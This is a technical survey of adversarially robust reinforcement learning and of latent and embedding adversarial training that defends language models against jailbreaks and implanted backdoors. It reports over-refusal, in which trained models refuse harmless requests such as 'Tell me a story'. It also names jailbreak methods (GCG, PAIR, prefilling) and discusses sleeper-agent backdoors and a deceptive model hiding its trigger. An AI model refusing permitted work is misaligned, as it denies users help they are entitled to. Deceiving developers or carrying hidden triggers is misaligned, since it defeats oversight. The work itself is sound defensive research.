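Training an agent to withstand small pixel changes does not necessarily help it withstand other changes to the screen. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) tested SA-DQN and RADIAL agents on screens with altered brightness or contrast, slight rotations and compression artefacts, and found that ordinary agents held up better than both. Such changes can easily fall outside the perturbation set. For example, raising the brightness by 2% of the full range changes every pixel by about 5/255.

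Certificates for single decisions rarely guarantee the outcome of a whole episode, even when perturbations stay within the perturbation set. If every decision in an episode is certified, as in Pong, the attacker cannot change the agent's actions, so the score for that starting position is certain. But every uncertified decision multiplies the number of possible episodes, and in Road Runner more than half of decisions are uncertified. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate the worst outcome with Greedy Worst-Case Reward, which avoids checking every sequence of actions.

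RADIAL's weights partly account for the future, because Q-values include later rewards, but only those the agent expects if nobody interferes again. A slight drift towards the edge of the road may reduce the total reward by 0.1 points if the car can correct it at the next step, and by far more if the attacker prevents every correction.

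## Bounding an agent's reward over a whole episode

An agent whose actions are hard to change can still choose a route on which one changed action ruins the episode. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo et al., 2025) gives the example of a valley with two bridges, one short and narrow, the other longer but wider. The short bridge is better in clear weather, and the wide one in fog. Penalizing changes in the agent's actions, as SA-PPO does, can make its steps steadier on either bridge but gives it no reason to choose the wide one.

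Suppose an agent at a fork chooses between two paths. It gets its reward one step later, when it walks along the chosen path, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9.

| Path | Reward for walking on | Reward if an attacker changes that action | Ordinary value at the fork | Worst-attack value at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10 | −10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.9 × (−10) = −9 |
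| Wide | 8 | 7 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 |

The narrow path scores 1.8 points higher than the wide path in ordinary training, but 15.3 points lower if an attacker can change the next action.

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduces WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), which can be added to an ordinary algorithm such as PPO or DQN. During training, it estimates the policy's value under the worst attack without training an attacker.

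### The actions an attacker could cause

An attacker who alters observations can do harm only through the actions that the agent then takes. WocaR-RL therefore works with actions instead of observations. If the trained policy π always takes the same action for the same observation, the attacker can cause any action in the set

$$A_{adv}(s)=\{\pi(\hat s):\hat s\in B(s)\}$$

where B(s) again contains all allowed alterations of the true state s. On the narrow path, this set may contain both "walk on" and "step aside", which gives the worst-attack value of −9. But if no allowed disturbance can make the agent step aside, the set contains only "walk on", and the worst-attack value is 9, the same as the ordinary value. How dangerous a path is therefore depends on the policy as well as the path.

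Finding the exact set is hard, so WocaR-RL uses network bounds to find a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. For continuous actions, such as the torques at a robot's joints, the bounds give a lower and an upper limit for each control, and the larger set is the box between these limits. For discrete actions, the set includes every action whose upper limit is above the lower limits of all the other actions. In the driving example, the upper limit for accelerating (4.1) is above the lower limit for braking (3.8), so the set includes both. Because the bounds can be loose, the larger set may also include actions that no disturbance can cause.

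### The worst-attack Bellman operator

The ordinary Bellman equation calculates the value of an action from its immediate reward and the value of what the agent does next. Liang and colleagues replace the agent's next action with the worst one that an attacker could cause:

$$(TQ)(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{adv}(s')}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The operator T takes one table of Q-values and returns another, and each application adds the effects of attacks further into the future. In the definition of T, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, which is 0.9 in the example.

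Liang and colleagues prove that T is a contraction, which means that for any two tables Q₁ and Q₂,

$$\|TQ_1-TQ_2\|_\infty\le\gamma\,\|Q_1-Q_2\|_\infty$$

where the norm is the largest difference in any state and for any action. With γ = 0.9, each application reduces the largest error by at least 10%, so 44 applications reduce it to less than 1% of its original size. Every starting table therefore leads to the same result. That result is the total reward the agent expects after action a if the strongest possible attacker interferes at every later step.

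The operator selects the worst action in each state separately. This is enough because a disturbance affects the future only through the action it causes. The values the operator compares already include all later rewards and attacks, so it avoids the mistake of the earlier step-by-step attack, which caused needless braking instead of a more harmful drift.

Using the larger set of actions gives a lower bound on the worst-attack value, since a minimum over more options cannot be higher. Each application of T therefore gives values at or below the exact ones, and the final values are also at or below the exact ones. Suppose the bounds for the wide path wrongly include "turn back", an action worth 2. The estimated worst-attack value of the wide path then falls from 6.3 to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is still a correct lower bound but a looser one. Liang and colleagues suggest improving the method with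 tighter network bounds.

### Training a second critic

Real tasks have too many states for a table, so WocaR-RL trains a second critic network to estimate the worst-attack values, alongside the critic that estimates ordinary values. It learns from records that ordinary training has already collected, each containing a state, the action taken, the reward r and the next state. These records remain valid under attack because the attacker changes what the agent observes, not how the environment responds to an action.

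For each record, the critic's output should match the target

$$y=r+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{adv}(s')}Q_{worst}(s',a')$$

and training reduces the squared difference. If the agent steps from the fork onto the narrow path, for example, r is 0 and the target is 0.9 × min(10, −10) = −9. The agent doesn't have to be under attack when it takes this step.

With discrete actions, finding the minimum only requires comparing the values in the set. With continuous actions, WocaR-RL takes 50 gradient steps within the box to look for the action with the lowest value. This is still an inner search, but it never produces an altered observation, and it usually adjusts fewer numbers than a search over observations would. The simulated four-legged Ant, for example, has 8 controls and 111 sensor readings.

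The lower bound applies to exact values, but a trained critic's estimates can be too high or too low. The gradient search may miss the worst action, which makes the estimate too high. The records may also contain few examples of harmful actions. If the agent never stepped off the narrow path during training, the records contain no example of the −10 reward for doing so.

Liang and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with the actual rewards under PA-AD, the strongest attack in their tests, on Walker2d and Ant. Both followed the same trend during training, but their scales differed because the algorithm normalises rewards. The comparison therefore does not show whether the estimates were lower bounds.

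### How the worst-attack values change the policy

WocaR-RL adds two terms to the usual loss:

$$L=L_{RL}+\kappa_{1}L_{worst}+\kappa_{2}L_{reg},\qquad L_{worst}=-\frac1N\sum_{s}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q_{worst}(s,a)$$

L_worst, which is averaged over the N states in a batch, makes actions with high worst-attack values more likely. If the agent ranks actions by their ordinary value plus κ₁ times their worst-attack value, the narrow path gets 9 − 9κ₁ and the wide path gets 7.2 + 6.3κ₁. The agent therefore prefers the wide path once κ₁ exceeds about 0.12.

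This preference doesn't help if an attacker can change the choice at the fork itself. The agent may then prefer the wide path and still end up on the narrow one. L_worst cannot prevent this directly, because it treats the critic's values as given and does not penalise the policy when disturbances change its actions.

The term L_reg does penalise such changes. It is SA-PPO's penalty multiplied by a weight for the importance of each state:

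$$w(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where Q is the ordinary value. The weight is 10 − (−10) = 20 on the narrow path but only 8 − 7 = 1 on the wide one, so training works hardest to keep the agent's actions stable where a mistake costs most. In the game Pong, Liang and colleagues found high weights when the ball was close to the agent's paddle.

At the fork, the weight is only 9 − 7.2 = 1.8, because ordinary values ignore later attacks. PPO has no ordinary Q-values, so in its version, as Andam and colleagues describe it, the weight is the ordinary value of the state minus the lowest worst-attack value of any action. Once the agent prefers the wide path, this gives 7.2 − (−9) = 16.2 at the fork, which better reflects the possible damage.

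### Results with WocaR-RL

Liang and colleagues tested WocaR-RL on four MuJoCo tasks and four Atari games. On Walker2d, the WocaR-RL agent earned 20% more reward under the strongest attack than the agent trained with PA-ATLA-PPO, which uses a learned PA-AD attacker during training. WocaR-RL also needed about half the training samples and running time. The PA-ATLA-PPO agent learned to hop on one leg, while the WocaR-RL agent lowered its body. Liang and colleagues suggest the hopping may be a sign of overfitting to one attacker.

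The Bank Heist results show how much testing with a step-by-step attack can underestimate the damage from an attacker that plans ahead. The table gives average scores, and the attacks could change each pixel by up to 3/255.

| Agent | No attack | Step-by-step gradient attack | Learned PA-AD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1,308 | 0 | 102 |
| SA-DQN | 1,245 | 1,176 | 489 |
| RADIAL | 1,178 | 1,176 | 508 |
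| WocaR-RL | 1,220 | 1,214 | 754 |

SA-DQN and RADIAL lost almost nothing under the step-by-step attack but more than half of their score under the learned one. WocaR-RL lost less under the learned attack, but still 38%. The differences were smaller in Pong, where WocaR-RL scored 19.7 under the learned attack, SA-DQN 18.7 and RADIAL 13.2. Training WocaR-RL took about 18 hours, one hour more than training RADIAL.

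### Later comparisons of WocaR-RL

More recent tests found WocaR-RL less reliable. Nakanishi and colleagues compared several methods for PPO and reported the lowest average reward that each agent earned under any of their attacks:

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO's penalty | 2,839 | 1,528 | 281 | 3,196 |
| ATLA | 3,504 | 1,806 | 2,359 | 2,408 |
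| PA-ATLA | 3,235 | 1,020 | 1,625 | 2,700 |
| WocaR-RL | 1,566 | 1,575 | 3,791 | −637 |

WocaR-RL was clearly the best on Walker2d, the task for which Liang and colleagues reported the 20% improvement. On HalfCheetah and Ant, it was the worst of the four methods. But it trained for only 2 million steps on the first three tasks, while the two ATLA methods trained for 10 million. On Ant, it trained for 10 million steps and they trained for 20 million.

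Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, separated the effect of the second critic from that of the penalty. They used the same training budget and number of attackers as in their comparison described earlier. The table gives the reward under the worst attacker. Its first row shows the second critic without any penalty, so it does not represent the full 2022 method.

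| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL's critic alone | −89 | 596 | 185 |
| SA-PPO's penalty alone | 3,796 | 1,129 | 401 |
| Critic and penalty | 4,397 | 1,151 | 4,444 |
| RADIAL alone | 4,028 | 859 | 543 |
| RADIAL and penalty | 4,614 | 1,054 | 3,977 |

On Walker2d, neither the critic nor the penalty worked alone, but together they raised the worst reward to 4,444. This fits the fork example, where the agent needs both to prefer the wide path and to make a choice that an attacker cannot easily change. Adding the penalty to the critic lowered the ordinary reward from 6,403 to 4,800. On Hopper, adding the critic to the penalty made almost no difference.

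However, the second critic is not clearly better than RADIAL's loss. With the same penalty added, RADIAL did better on HalfCheetah and slightly worse on the other two tasks. RADIAL does not estimate what later attacks could do, so much of the benefit in these tests may come from combining two losses rather than from looking ahead.

Andam and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the combination. They prove that

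$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{worst})\le-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E[A_{worst}]+2\alpha\,\mathbb E[D_{TV}(\pi,\pi_{worst})]$$

J(π) is the expected total reward without an attack, and π_worst is the same policy under the strongest attack. A_worst is the advantage computed from worst-attack values, which the second critic helps to raise. D_TV is the change in action probabilities, which the penalty reduces. As in Zhang and colleagues' inequality for SA-PPO, the constant α is so large that the result gives a reason to use both terms but no useful guarantee.

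Differences between papers and code complicate the comparison with the original results. In their work on adversarial importance sampling, Andam and colleagues report that the released WocaR-RL code omits the importance weight. The code also computes the set of possible actions with ε = 0.01 on every task, although the attacks use values from 0.05 to 0.15. If the published results came from this code, the critic considered only some of the actions that the test attacks could cause, and its values were not lower bounds for those attacks.

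The two groups also got different results for the critic without the penalty. Liang and colleagues found that WocaR-RL still did better than the ATLA methods on Hopper. In Andam and colleagues' tests, the critic alone had a worst reward of 596, compared with 869 for ATLA. The much larger number of attackers may explain part of the difference.

### Setting the weights during training

Developers normally choose the weight of a robustness term by trial and error and then keep it fixed. Andam and colleagues instead set a limit on how much reward an attack may take away and adjust the weight λ during training:

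$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\nu\,(C-\Delta_{max})\big)$$

C is an estimate of the loss under attack, Δ_max is the limit and ν is a step size. If the agent earns 5,000 points without an attack and the limit is 20% of that, λ rises when the estimated loss exceeds 1,000 points and falls when the estimate is lower.

Versions of this approach had the highest worst-case reward on all three tasks, with 4,802 on HalfCheetah, 1,487 on Hopper and 4,644 on Walker2d. A version based on worst-attack values instead required that the worst-case reward not fall from one update to the next. It did well on HalfCheetah but reached only 1,603 on Walker2d. A stricter limit did not always help. When the limit changed from 20% to 10%, one agent's reward under attack on HalfCheetah fell from 4,680 to 888. Training aims for these limits but does not guarantee them, because it omits some terms of the bound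 and estimates others from recorded episodes.

### Estimates without a second critic

Andam and colleagues' Advis method uses only recorded episodes to estimate the reward under attack. Like RADIAL, it takes the worst probability that a disturbance could give each recorded action. It then divides this by the action's original probability. The product of these ratios across the steps weights the episode's reward, so episodes that would become more likely under attack count for more.

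Multiplying ratios makes the estimate unstable. In the earlier steering example, the ratio was 0.535 for a good action and 1.649 for a bad one. The weight is about 0.002 after ten good actions and about 150 after ten bad ones, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate. Andam and colleagues use shorter parts of episodes and less variable forms of the estimate to reduce this instability. Each worst probability may also require a different disturbance. The probabilities need not belong to any single policy, so the result is an estimate, not a bound.

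The worst rewards with Advis were 4,111 on HalfCheetah, 1,569 on Hopper and 2,155 on Walker2d. Advis beat the combination of critic and penalty only on Hopper. Training with Advis on HalfCheetah took 1.7 hours with a similar batch size, compared with 2.5 hours for WocaR-RL's critic alone.

Nakanishi and colleagues use the agent's own Q-values to choose harmful observations. In one version of their method, VALT, the probability of each altered observation is proportional to e^(−V/α) if all are equally likely beforehand. V is the value of the actions that the observation leads to, and a smaller α gives a more aggressive attacker. With α = 10, if one observation on the narrow path leads to 10 points and another to −10, the attacker chooses the worse one 88% of the time. On the wide path, where the outcomes are 8 and 7, it chooses the worse one only 52% of the time.

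VALT needs no extra episodes to train an attacker, but it does generate altered observations, so it is only partly a relaxed loss. This version uses SAC, which can learn from old records and so needs fewer new ones. It earned worst-case rewards of 3,584 on HalfCheetah, 2,986 on Hopper, 4,981 on Walker2d and 2,757 on Ant in at most 3 million training steps. Nakanishi and colleagues also tried combining WocaR-RL with SAC, but the combination did not perform consistently.

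*TCRL* (2026) applies the same idea to safety limits. Without constructing an attacker, it trains a network to estimate the worst-case safety cost under attacks whose disturbances are linked over time.

### Uncertain rewards and dynamics

In robust decision processes, the agent observes the true state, but its model of the rewards or the dynamics may be wrong. The direct approach is to search for the worst possible model at every update. For some sets of possible errors, the worst case has a formula, much like the one for logistic regression, that training can use as a penalty on the policy.

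Suppose the policy takes action a with probability π(a) in some state, and the rewards r(a) can change by δ(a). If the vector of changes can have a length of at most α, chosen separately in each state, then

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\alpha}\sum_a\pi(a)\,[r(a)+\delta(a)]=\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)-\alpha\,\|\pi\|_2$$

The length ‖π‖₂ is 1 if the agent always takes the same action and 0.71 if it chooses between two with equal probability. With rewards of 10 and 9 and α = 2, always taking the better action guarantees 10 − 2 = 8 points on average. Choosing between the two with equal probability guarantees 9.5 − 1.41 = 8.09, which is slightly more.

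This result depends on the shape of the set. If each reward can fall by up to α independently, the worst case lowers all of them by α. Every policy therefore incurs the same penalty, which gives the agent no reason to randomise.

*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) shows that decision processes with a penalty on the policy are a special case of robust ones with uncertain rewards. Solving these robust problems therefore need not have a higher time complexity than solving the penalised ones. A longer version, *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), proves that a policy's robust and penalised values are equal when the penalty matches the set of possible errors.

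For uncertain dynamics, the penalty also depends on the values of the next states, which form a vector v. If the table of transition probabilities from a state can change by a total length of at most β, the penalty is βγ‖π‖₂‖v‖₂. For example, the penalty is 12.1 when β = 0.1, γ = 0.9, the next states are worth 100 and 90, and the policy always takes the same action.

This formula allows changes that stop the probabilities from summing to 1. If they must still sum to 1, an error can only move probability from the better state to the worse one, and the loss is at most 0.64. The formula is exact without that constraint but about 19 times too pessimistic with it. It also treats errors in different states as independent, so it can overstate the risk when one cause, such as an icy road, affects them all.

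### What an entropy bonus protects against

Entropy measures how random a policy is:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

Maximum entropy reinforcement learning adds this quantity to the reward, originally to encourage exploration. Eysenbach and Levine's *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) connects the bonus to a worst case. For a single decision, let Δ(a) be the amount by which the reward for action a falls, with a negative number for a rise. If every action has some probability, then

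$$\min_{\sum_a e^{\Delta(a)}\le e^{\varepsilon}}\;\sum_a\pi(a)\,[r(a)-\Delta(a)]=\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)+H(\pi)-\varepsilon$$

The constant ε is the same for all policies, so maximising reward plus entropy also maximises the worst-case reward over this set.

With two actions and ε = log 2, no reward can fall by more than 0.69, and if one falls by 0.5, the other must rise by at least 1.05. Lowering both by even 0.1 is not allowed. In longer episodes, the limit applies to the logarithm of the sum, averaged over the states the policy visits and added up over time, so the set of allowed changes depends on the policy.

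For dynamics, the result is a lower bound and not an equality. It requires positive rewards, and training must use their logarithms and add a bonus for unpredictable next states. If p is the original probability of moving to a state and p̃ is the changed one, the allowed changes satisfy

$$\mathbb E_{\pi,p}\left[\sum_t\log\sum_{a',s'}\frac{p(s'\mid s_t,a')}{\tilde p(s'\mid s_t,a')}\right]\le\varepsilon$$

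with integrals instead of the inner sum for continuous states and actions. A locked door that makes a previously possible move impossible is outside this set, because p̃ is then zero and the ratio is infinite.

The bonus can still lead to sensible choices in the example with two paths. If each unit of entropy is worth 5 points, the best achievable reward plus bonus is 10.1 on the narrow path and 11.0 on the wide one. The wide path scores higher because both actions there are acceptable, so the agent can act randomly without losing much reward. But the agent takes the narrow path 46% of the time, unless its choices become deterministic after training. If a unit of entropy is worth less than about 3.6 points, the agent prefers the narrow path.

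*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that, for any set of possible rewards, maximum entropy training on some reward function produces the robust policy. The proof uses the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities as that reward function, so one has to solve the robust problem first.

None of these formulas for rewards and dynamics covers altered observations, because they assume that the agent sees the true state. SAC trains with an entropy bonus, and in tests by Nakanishi and colleagues, its reward under attack fell only slightly on Hopper, from 3,199 to 2,979, but fell from 10,985 to −51 on HalfCheetah.

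## Perturbing a language model's embeddings and activations

Some methods for language models keep the inner search of adversarial training but run it over the model's internal vectors, so the search can follow gradients and doesn't have to produce a prompt. Continuous adversarial training changes the embeddings of a prompt's tokens, and latent adversarial training changes activations deeper in the network, but neither method guarantees robustness.

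ASCC, described earlier, searches only among mixtures of listed synonyms. The methods for chatbots allow any change up to a certain size, because people who try to misuse a chatbot can write whatever they like. They mostly use jailbreaks, prompts that make a model comply with a request it has been trained to refuse.

### Why attack the activations

In 2022 the alignment researcher Adam Jermyn proposed latent adversarial training as a way to find harmful behaviour that developers cannot trigger with a prompt. Suppose a model behaves badly only when its prompt contains the solution to a cryptographic problem that nobody can solve. No search over prompts will find this failure. But the network must have activations that indicate a valid solution and cause the bad behaviour. An adversary that can change activations can produce these directly, without solving the problem, and developers can then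 train the model to behave well even when they are present.

One reader doubted that finding the right activations would be any easier than finding the right input. Gradients help, since one backward pass shows how a small change to each activation would affect the output. But they can miss the switch if it is a ReLU neuron far below its threshold, because small changes to its input then have no effect and the gradient is zero.

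Without limits, the adversary will always be able to make the model fail. For example, it could make a model output a forbidden word by pushing the final layer's activations towards that word, which would reveal nothing about the model's own tendencies. Jermyn suggested barring the adversary from changing the last few layers, letting it change at most about 10% of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change. Developers could relax these limits as the model became more robust.

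Another reader asked whether this training would encourage a model to scramble its internals so that the adversary could no longer find the switch. Someone replied that a model could do this only if it knew and controlled its own activations. That answers the worry about deliberate scrambling, but gradient descent might scramble the internals even if the model had no such knowledge or control, as it can produce gradient masking in image classifiers.

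Jermyn thought the method would fail once a model had learned to deceive its developers robustly. He hoped it could work earlier in training, while the switch was still a simple circuit.

### The training loop

The most common version uses harmful requests, each paired with a safe answer y_safe and a harmful answer y_harm. Each update has three steps:

1. Run the model on the request up to the chosen layer, which gives the activations h. For continuous adversarial training, h is the embeddings.
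2. Take k gradient steps on a change δ to make the harmful answer more likely. If δ becomes longer than the radius ε, shrink it back to length ε.
3. Keep δ fixed and update the model's weights to reduce the loss

$$-\log p(y_{safe}\mid h+\delta)\;+\;\log p(y_{harm}\mid h+\delta)\;+\;\lambda L_{ordinary}$$

The first term rewards the safe answer, the second penalises the harmful one, and the third preserves the model's behaviour on ordinary requests.

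For example, suppose a model can give only these two answers, and the log-odds of the safe one are 3h₁ − 4h₂. At h = (1, 0.25) the log-odds are 2, so the safe answer has a probability of 88%. With ε = 0.5, the most harmful change is δ = (−0.3, 0.4), which lowers this probability to 38%. A gradient step of size 1 on the first two terms, taken at the changed activations, changes the weights from 3 and −4 to 3.7 and −3.35. After this step, the most harmful change of length 0.5 lowers the safe answer's probability only to 59%.

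The second term can fall without limit as the harmful answer becomes less likely, so training could keep reducing it while everything else gets worse. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) therefore weakens the first two terms beyond a cut-off. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) later found that removing these cut-offs improved robustness.

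Without the third term, a model can reduce the loss by refusing every request. The term can be the usual training loss on harmless conversations, or a penalty for departing from the original model's output probabilities on them. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) generally got better results with the penalty. Xhonneux and colleagues' second method, CAPO, needs no harmless conversations because its loss already compares the probabilities of both answers with the original model's.

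An untargeted search looks for any change that makes the right answer less likely, so it doesn't need a harmful answer as a target. Sheshadri and colleagues found that untargeted training worked about as well as targeted training against some attacks but much worse against others.

### Choosing the layer and the radius

There is no formula for the best layer or radius, so researchers try several. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) settled on early layers for language models, layer 3 of 24 in one and layer 4 of 32 in another. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by perturbing four layers spaced through the network, each with its own radius. In their jailbreak experiments, these included layer 30 of a 32-layer model, although Jermyn had advised keeping the adversary away from the last layers.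 They also limited the length of each perturbation but not the number of activations it could affect.

The best settings can also depend on the task. When He and colleagues trained the small language model Pythia-1.4B, they attacked layer 4 for classifying film reviews, layer 12 for detecting spam and layer 18 for a password task. They used a radius of 0.2 for the first two tasks and 0.3 for the third.

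A given radius is hard to interpret because one neuron's activations may vary a hundred times as much as another's, whereas all pixels use the same scale. Casper and colleagues tried adjusting for these differences and found no clear benefit. They also kept each changed activation within the range seen in the current batch, to avoid unrealistic values. For embeddings, Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius to 5–10% of the average size of a token's embedding, depending on the model.

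Training has little effect if the radius is too small, but if it is too large, the allowed changes can turn a harmful request's vectors into those of a harmless one, and the model then has to refuse both. So if a model refuses harmless requests, which is called over-refusal, the radius or layer may be wrong. When Xhonneux and colleagues varied the radius and another setting on one model, the resulting models ranged from robust but useless to slightly more useful but less robust than the original.

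Standard tests can miss over-refusal because multiple-choice tests usually leave out the chat template (the markers that surround a user's message in normal use), and a model may refuse far more often with it. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2, a model trained on discrete attacks, refused "Tell me a story" because harmful requests in its training data used the same imperative form.

Even a test designed to measure over-refusal can give a misleading result. *MixAT* (2025) reports that a model from Xhonneux and colleagues answered 97.5% of their own 40 harmless requests but only 50.8% of the 250 in XSTest, which are harmless but can look harmful.

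### Removing hidden triggers

Researchers can study hidden behaviour by implanting a backdoor, also called a trojan, which makes a model behave differently when a particular trigger appears. Casper and colleagues implanted backdoors in three kinds of model, then trained each on clean data. During this training, they compared adversarial changes to activations with adversarial changes to the input (embeddings, for text) and random changes to activations. The attacks were untargeted, so this training did not involve the triggers.

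For an image classifier, latent training gave the best combinations of robustness and accuracy on clean images. Its improvement on this measure was 68% larger than that of ordinary adversarial training, both against 18 unfamiliar attacks and for backdoors triggered by a small patch. The improvement was only 1.5% larger for backdoors triggered by natural features, and only about 1% larger for a text classifier trained on Ziegler and colleagues' data about injuries.

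The results for a chatbot, Llama 2 7B, were contradictory. Casper and colleagues implanted the same backdoors in two experiments with different training data. Latent training was better at removing the backdoors in one experiment, and perturbing embeddings was better in the other. In some runs, all three kinds of training, including training with random changes, strengthened the backdoors.

Sheshadri and colleagues got much better results with targeted attacks on five chatbots that gave harmful answers when a prompt contained a keyword. Their training used examples of harmful text but not the keywords. A reward model then scored the chatbots' answers to prompts containing the keyword, with higher scores for safer answers. For one backdoor, the score rose from −12.9 to −8.7 after ordinary training on preferred and rejected answers, and to 2.7 when the training also included latent attacks.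 For another, it rose from −4.6 to −4.3 after ordinary training and to 0.0 with latent attacks.

They suggest that the method solves the problem found in the earlier "sleeper agents" experiment, where adversarial training strengthened a backdoor. But they tested different models, whose backdoors did not resist removal. A model that deceives its developers might hide its backdoor's trigger better, so these experiments only partly address Jermyn's concern.

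Latent training may also suppress an ability without removing it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, then retrained them repeatedly on two examples of it. This restored 75% of the lost performance on average after ordinary forgetting methods, and 60% after methods that included latent attacks.

### Early results against jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the chatbot Llama 3 8B to resist jailbreaks. The last column of the table combines changes to embeddings with changes to activations, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

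| Attack | Success against original model | After refusal training | After refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

Refusal training alone produced most of the improvement, except against PAIR. Adding the perturbations further lowered the success rate of every jailbreak, but it also lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.9% to 61.3%. The perturbations helped even against PAIR and prefilling, which don't use the model's gradients, so the training must have done more than hide the gradients from an attacker. Sheshadri and colleagues left the question of what had changed inside the model to future work.

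Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether training a model only against attacks on its embeddings would also protect it against text attacks. They trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using ten gradient steps per attack. Robustness improved against GCG and two kinds of jailbreak, although one of these, PAIR, still often succeeded against two of the models. One version of the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 resisted all of these attacks on 40 test requests. Training the 2-billion-parameter Gemma the same way without the attacks did not make it more robust. Using one gradient step per attack instead of ten gave similar robustness but reduced usefulness slightly more.

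These methods are attractive mainly because they need little compute. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives the same reason for using embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues counted 166 million passes through the network for R2D2, 299 times as many as the 553,000 for CAPO.

The saving in processor time is smaller than the saving in passes. *MixAT* reports that CAT, Xhonneux and colleagues' other method, took about 13 GPU-hours, roughly a tenth of R2D2's 128. Sheshadri and colleagues' method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. This may be because most of R2D2's passes only evaluate candidate prompts, which a processor can do efficiently in large batches.

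### Adding real text back

*MixAT* retested these methods against a wider range of attacks and proposed one that combines changes to embeddings with changes to text. For half of the training batches, the new method replaces the harmful request with a paraphrase meant to persuade the model, then searches for a harmful change within a ball around the paraphrase's embeddings. For the other half, it searches within a ball around the original request's embeddings.

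The table shows the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded, followed by the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model answered. An ideal model would score 0 and 100.

| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 / 98.8 | 90.0 / 98.0 |
| R2D2, discrete attacks | 77.5 / 33.6 | not tested |
| CAT, embeddings | 67.5 / 50.0 | 82.5 / 48.4 |
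| Latent training, repeated | 97.5 / 93.2 | 67.5 / 84.4 |
| Latent training, published model | none available | 40.0 / 63.6 |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5 / 94.0 | 70.0 / 84.4 |
| MixAT | 15.0 / 74.0 | 25.0 / 40.0 |
| MixAT with some GCG attacks | 7.5 / 56.4 | 15.0 / 47.6 |

Training on paraphrases or vectors alone left both Zephyr and Llama 3 open to at least one attack on most requests, except for the published Llama 3 model from Sheshadri and colleagues. Repeating their training with the public code did not reproduce that model's robustness. Combining paraphrases and vectors gave much stronger protection. It also worked better than alternating between attacks on text and attacks on vectors, which gave attack success rates of 22.5% on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama 3.

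According to the abstract, attacks succeed less than 20% of the time against MixAT and more than 50% of the time against earlier defences. The Llama 3 results contradict both claims, since the rates there are 25% for MixAT and 40% for the published latent-trained model. That MixAT model also refuses 60% of XSTest's harmless requests, so its robustness comes with a large loss of helpfulness. The attack success rates are also imprecise because they are based on only 40 harmful requests. Six successes out of 40, for example, are consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 30%.

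Adding paraphrases takes little computation. Training Zephyr with MixAT cost an estimated $11, compared with $20 for CAT, which ran for more steps. Adding GCG attacks raised the cost to $80. The search for attacks has to continue throughout training. When all the attacks used to train Llama 3 came from the original model, the share of requests with a successful attack rose from 25% to 52.5%.

Developers can adjust the balance between robustness and refusals after training. MixAT stores what the model learns in small additional matrices, and multiplying these by a number below 1 weakens the effect of training. On Zephyr, multipliers between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness.

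### Does robustness to vectors carry over to text?

Training on vectors protects much better against some text attacks than others. In the *MixAT* tests, CAT lowered GCG's success rate against Qwen2.5 14B from 70% to 5%, but lowered PAIR's only from 82.5% to 72.5%. Against the 32B version, GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 12.5% and PAIR's from 97.5% to 65%.

The shape of the perturbation set may explain the difference. A ball around a request's embeddings keeps every token near its original position and meaning. A reworded request can have a different number of tokens in a different order, so it can be far outside the ball even if it means the same thing. GCG also changes the text, but it leaves the request itself unchanged.

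Xhonneux and colleagues concluded that robustness to embedding attacks carries over to text attacks, partly because losses under embedding attacks and under GCG had a correlation of 0.99 across versions of Gemma. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that this correlation comes from only about four models. The correlation also covers only GCG, the kind of attack for which later tests confirmed the benefit.

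The later *MixAT* tests reversed their result for PAIR, which had succeeded on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against CAT. In the *MixAT* tests, PAIR succeeded on 7.5% of requests against the published R2D2 model and 42.5% against their published CAT model.

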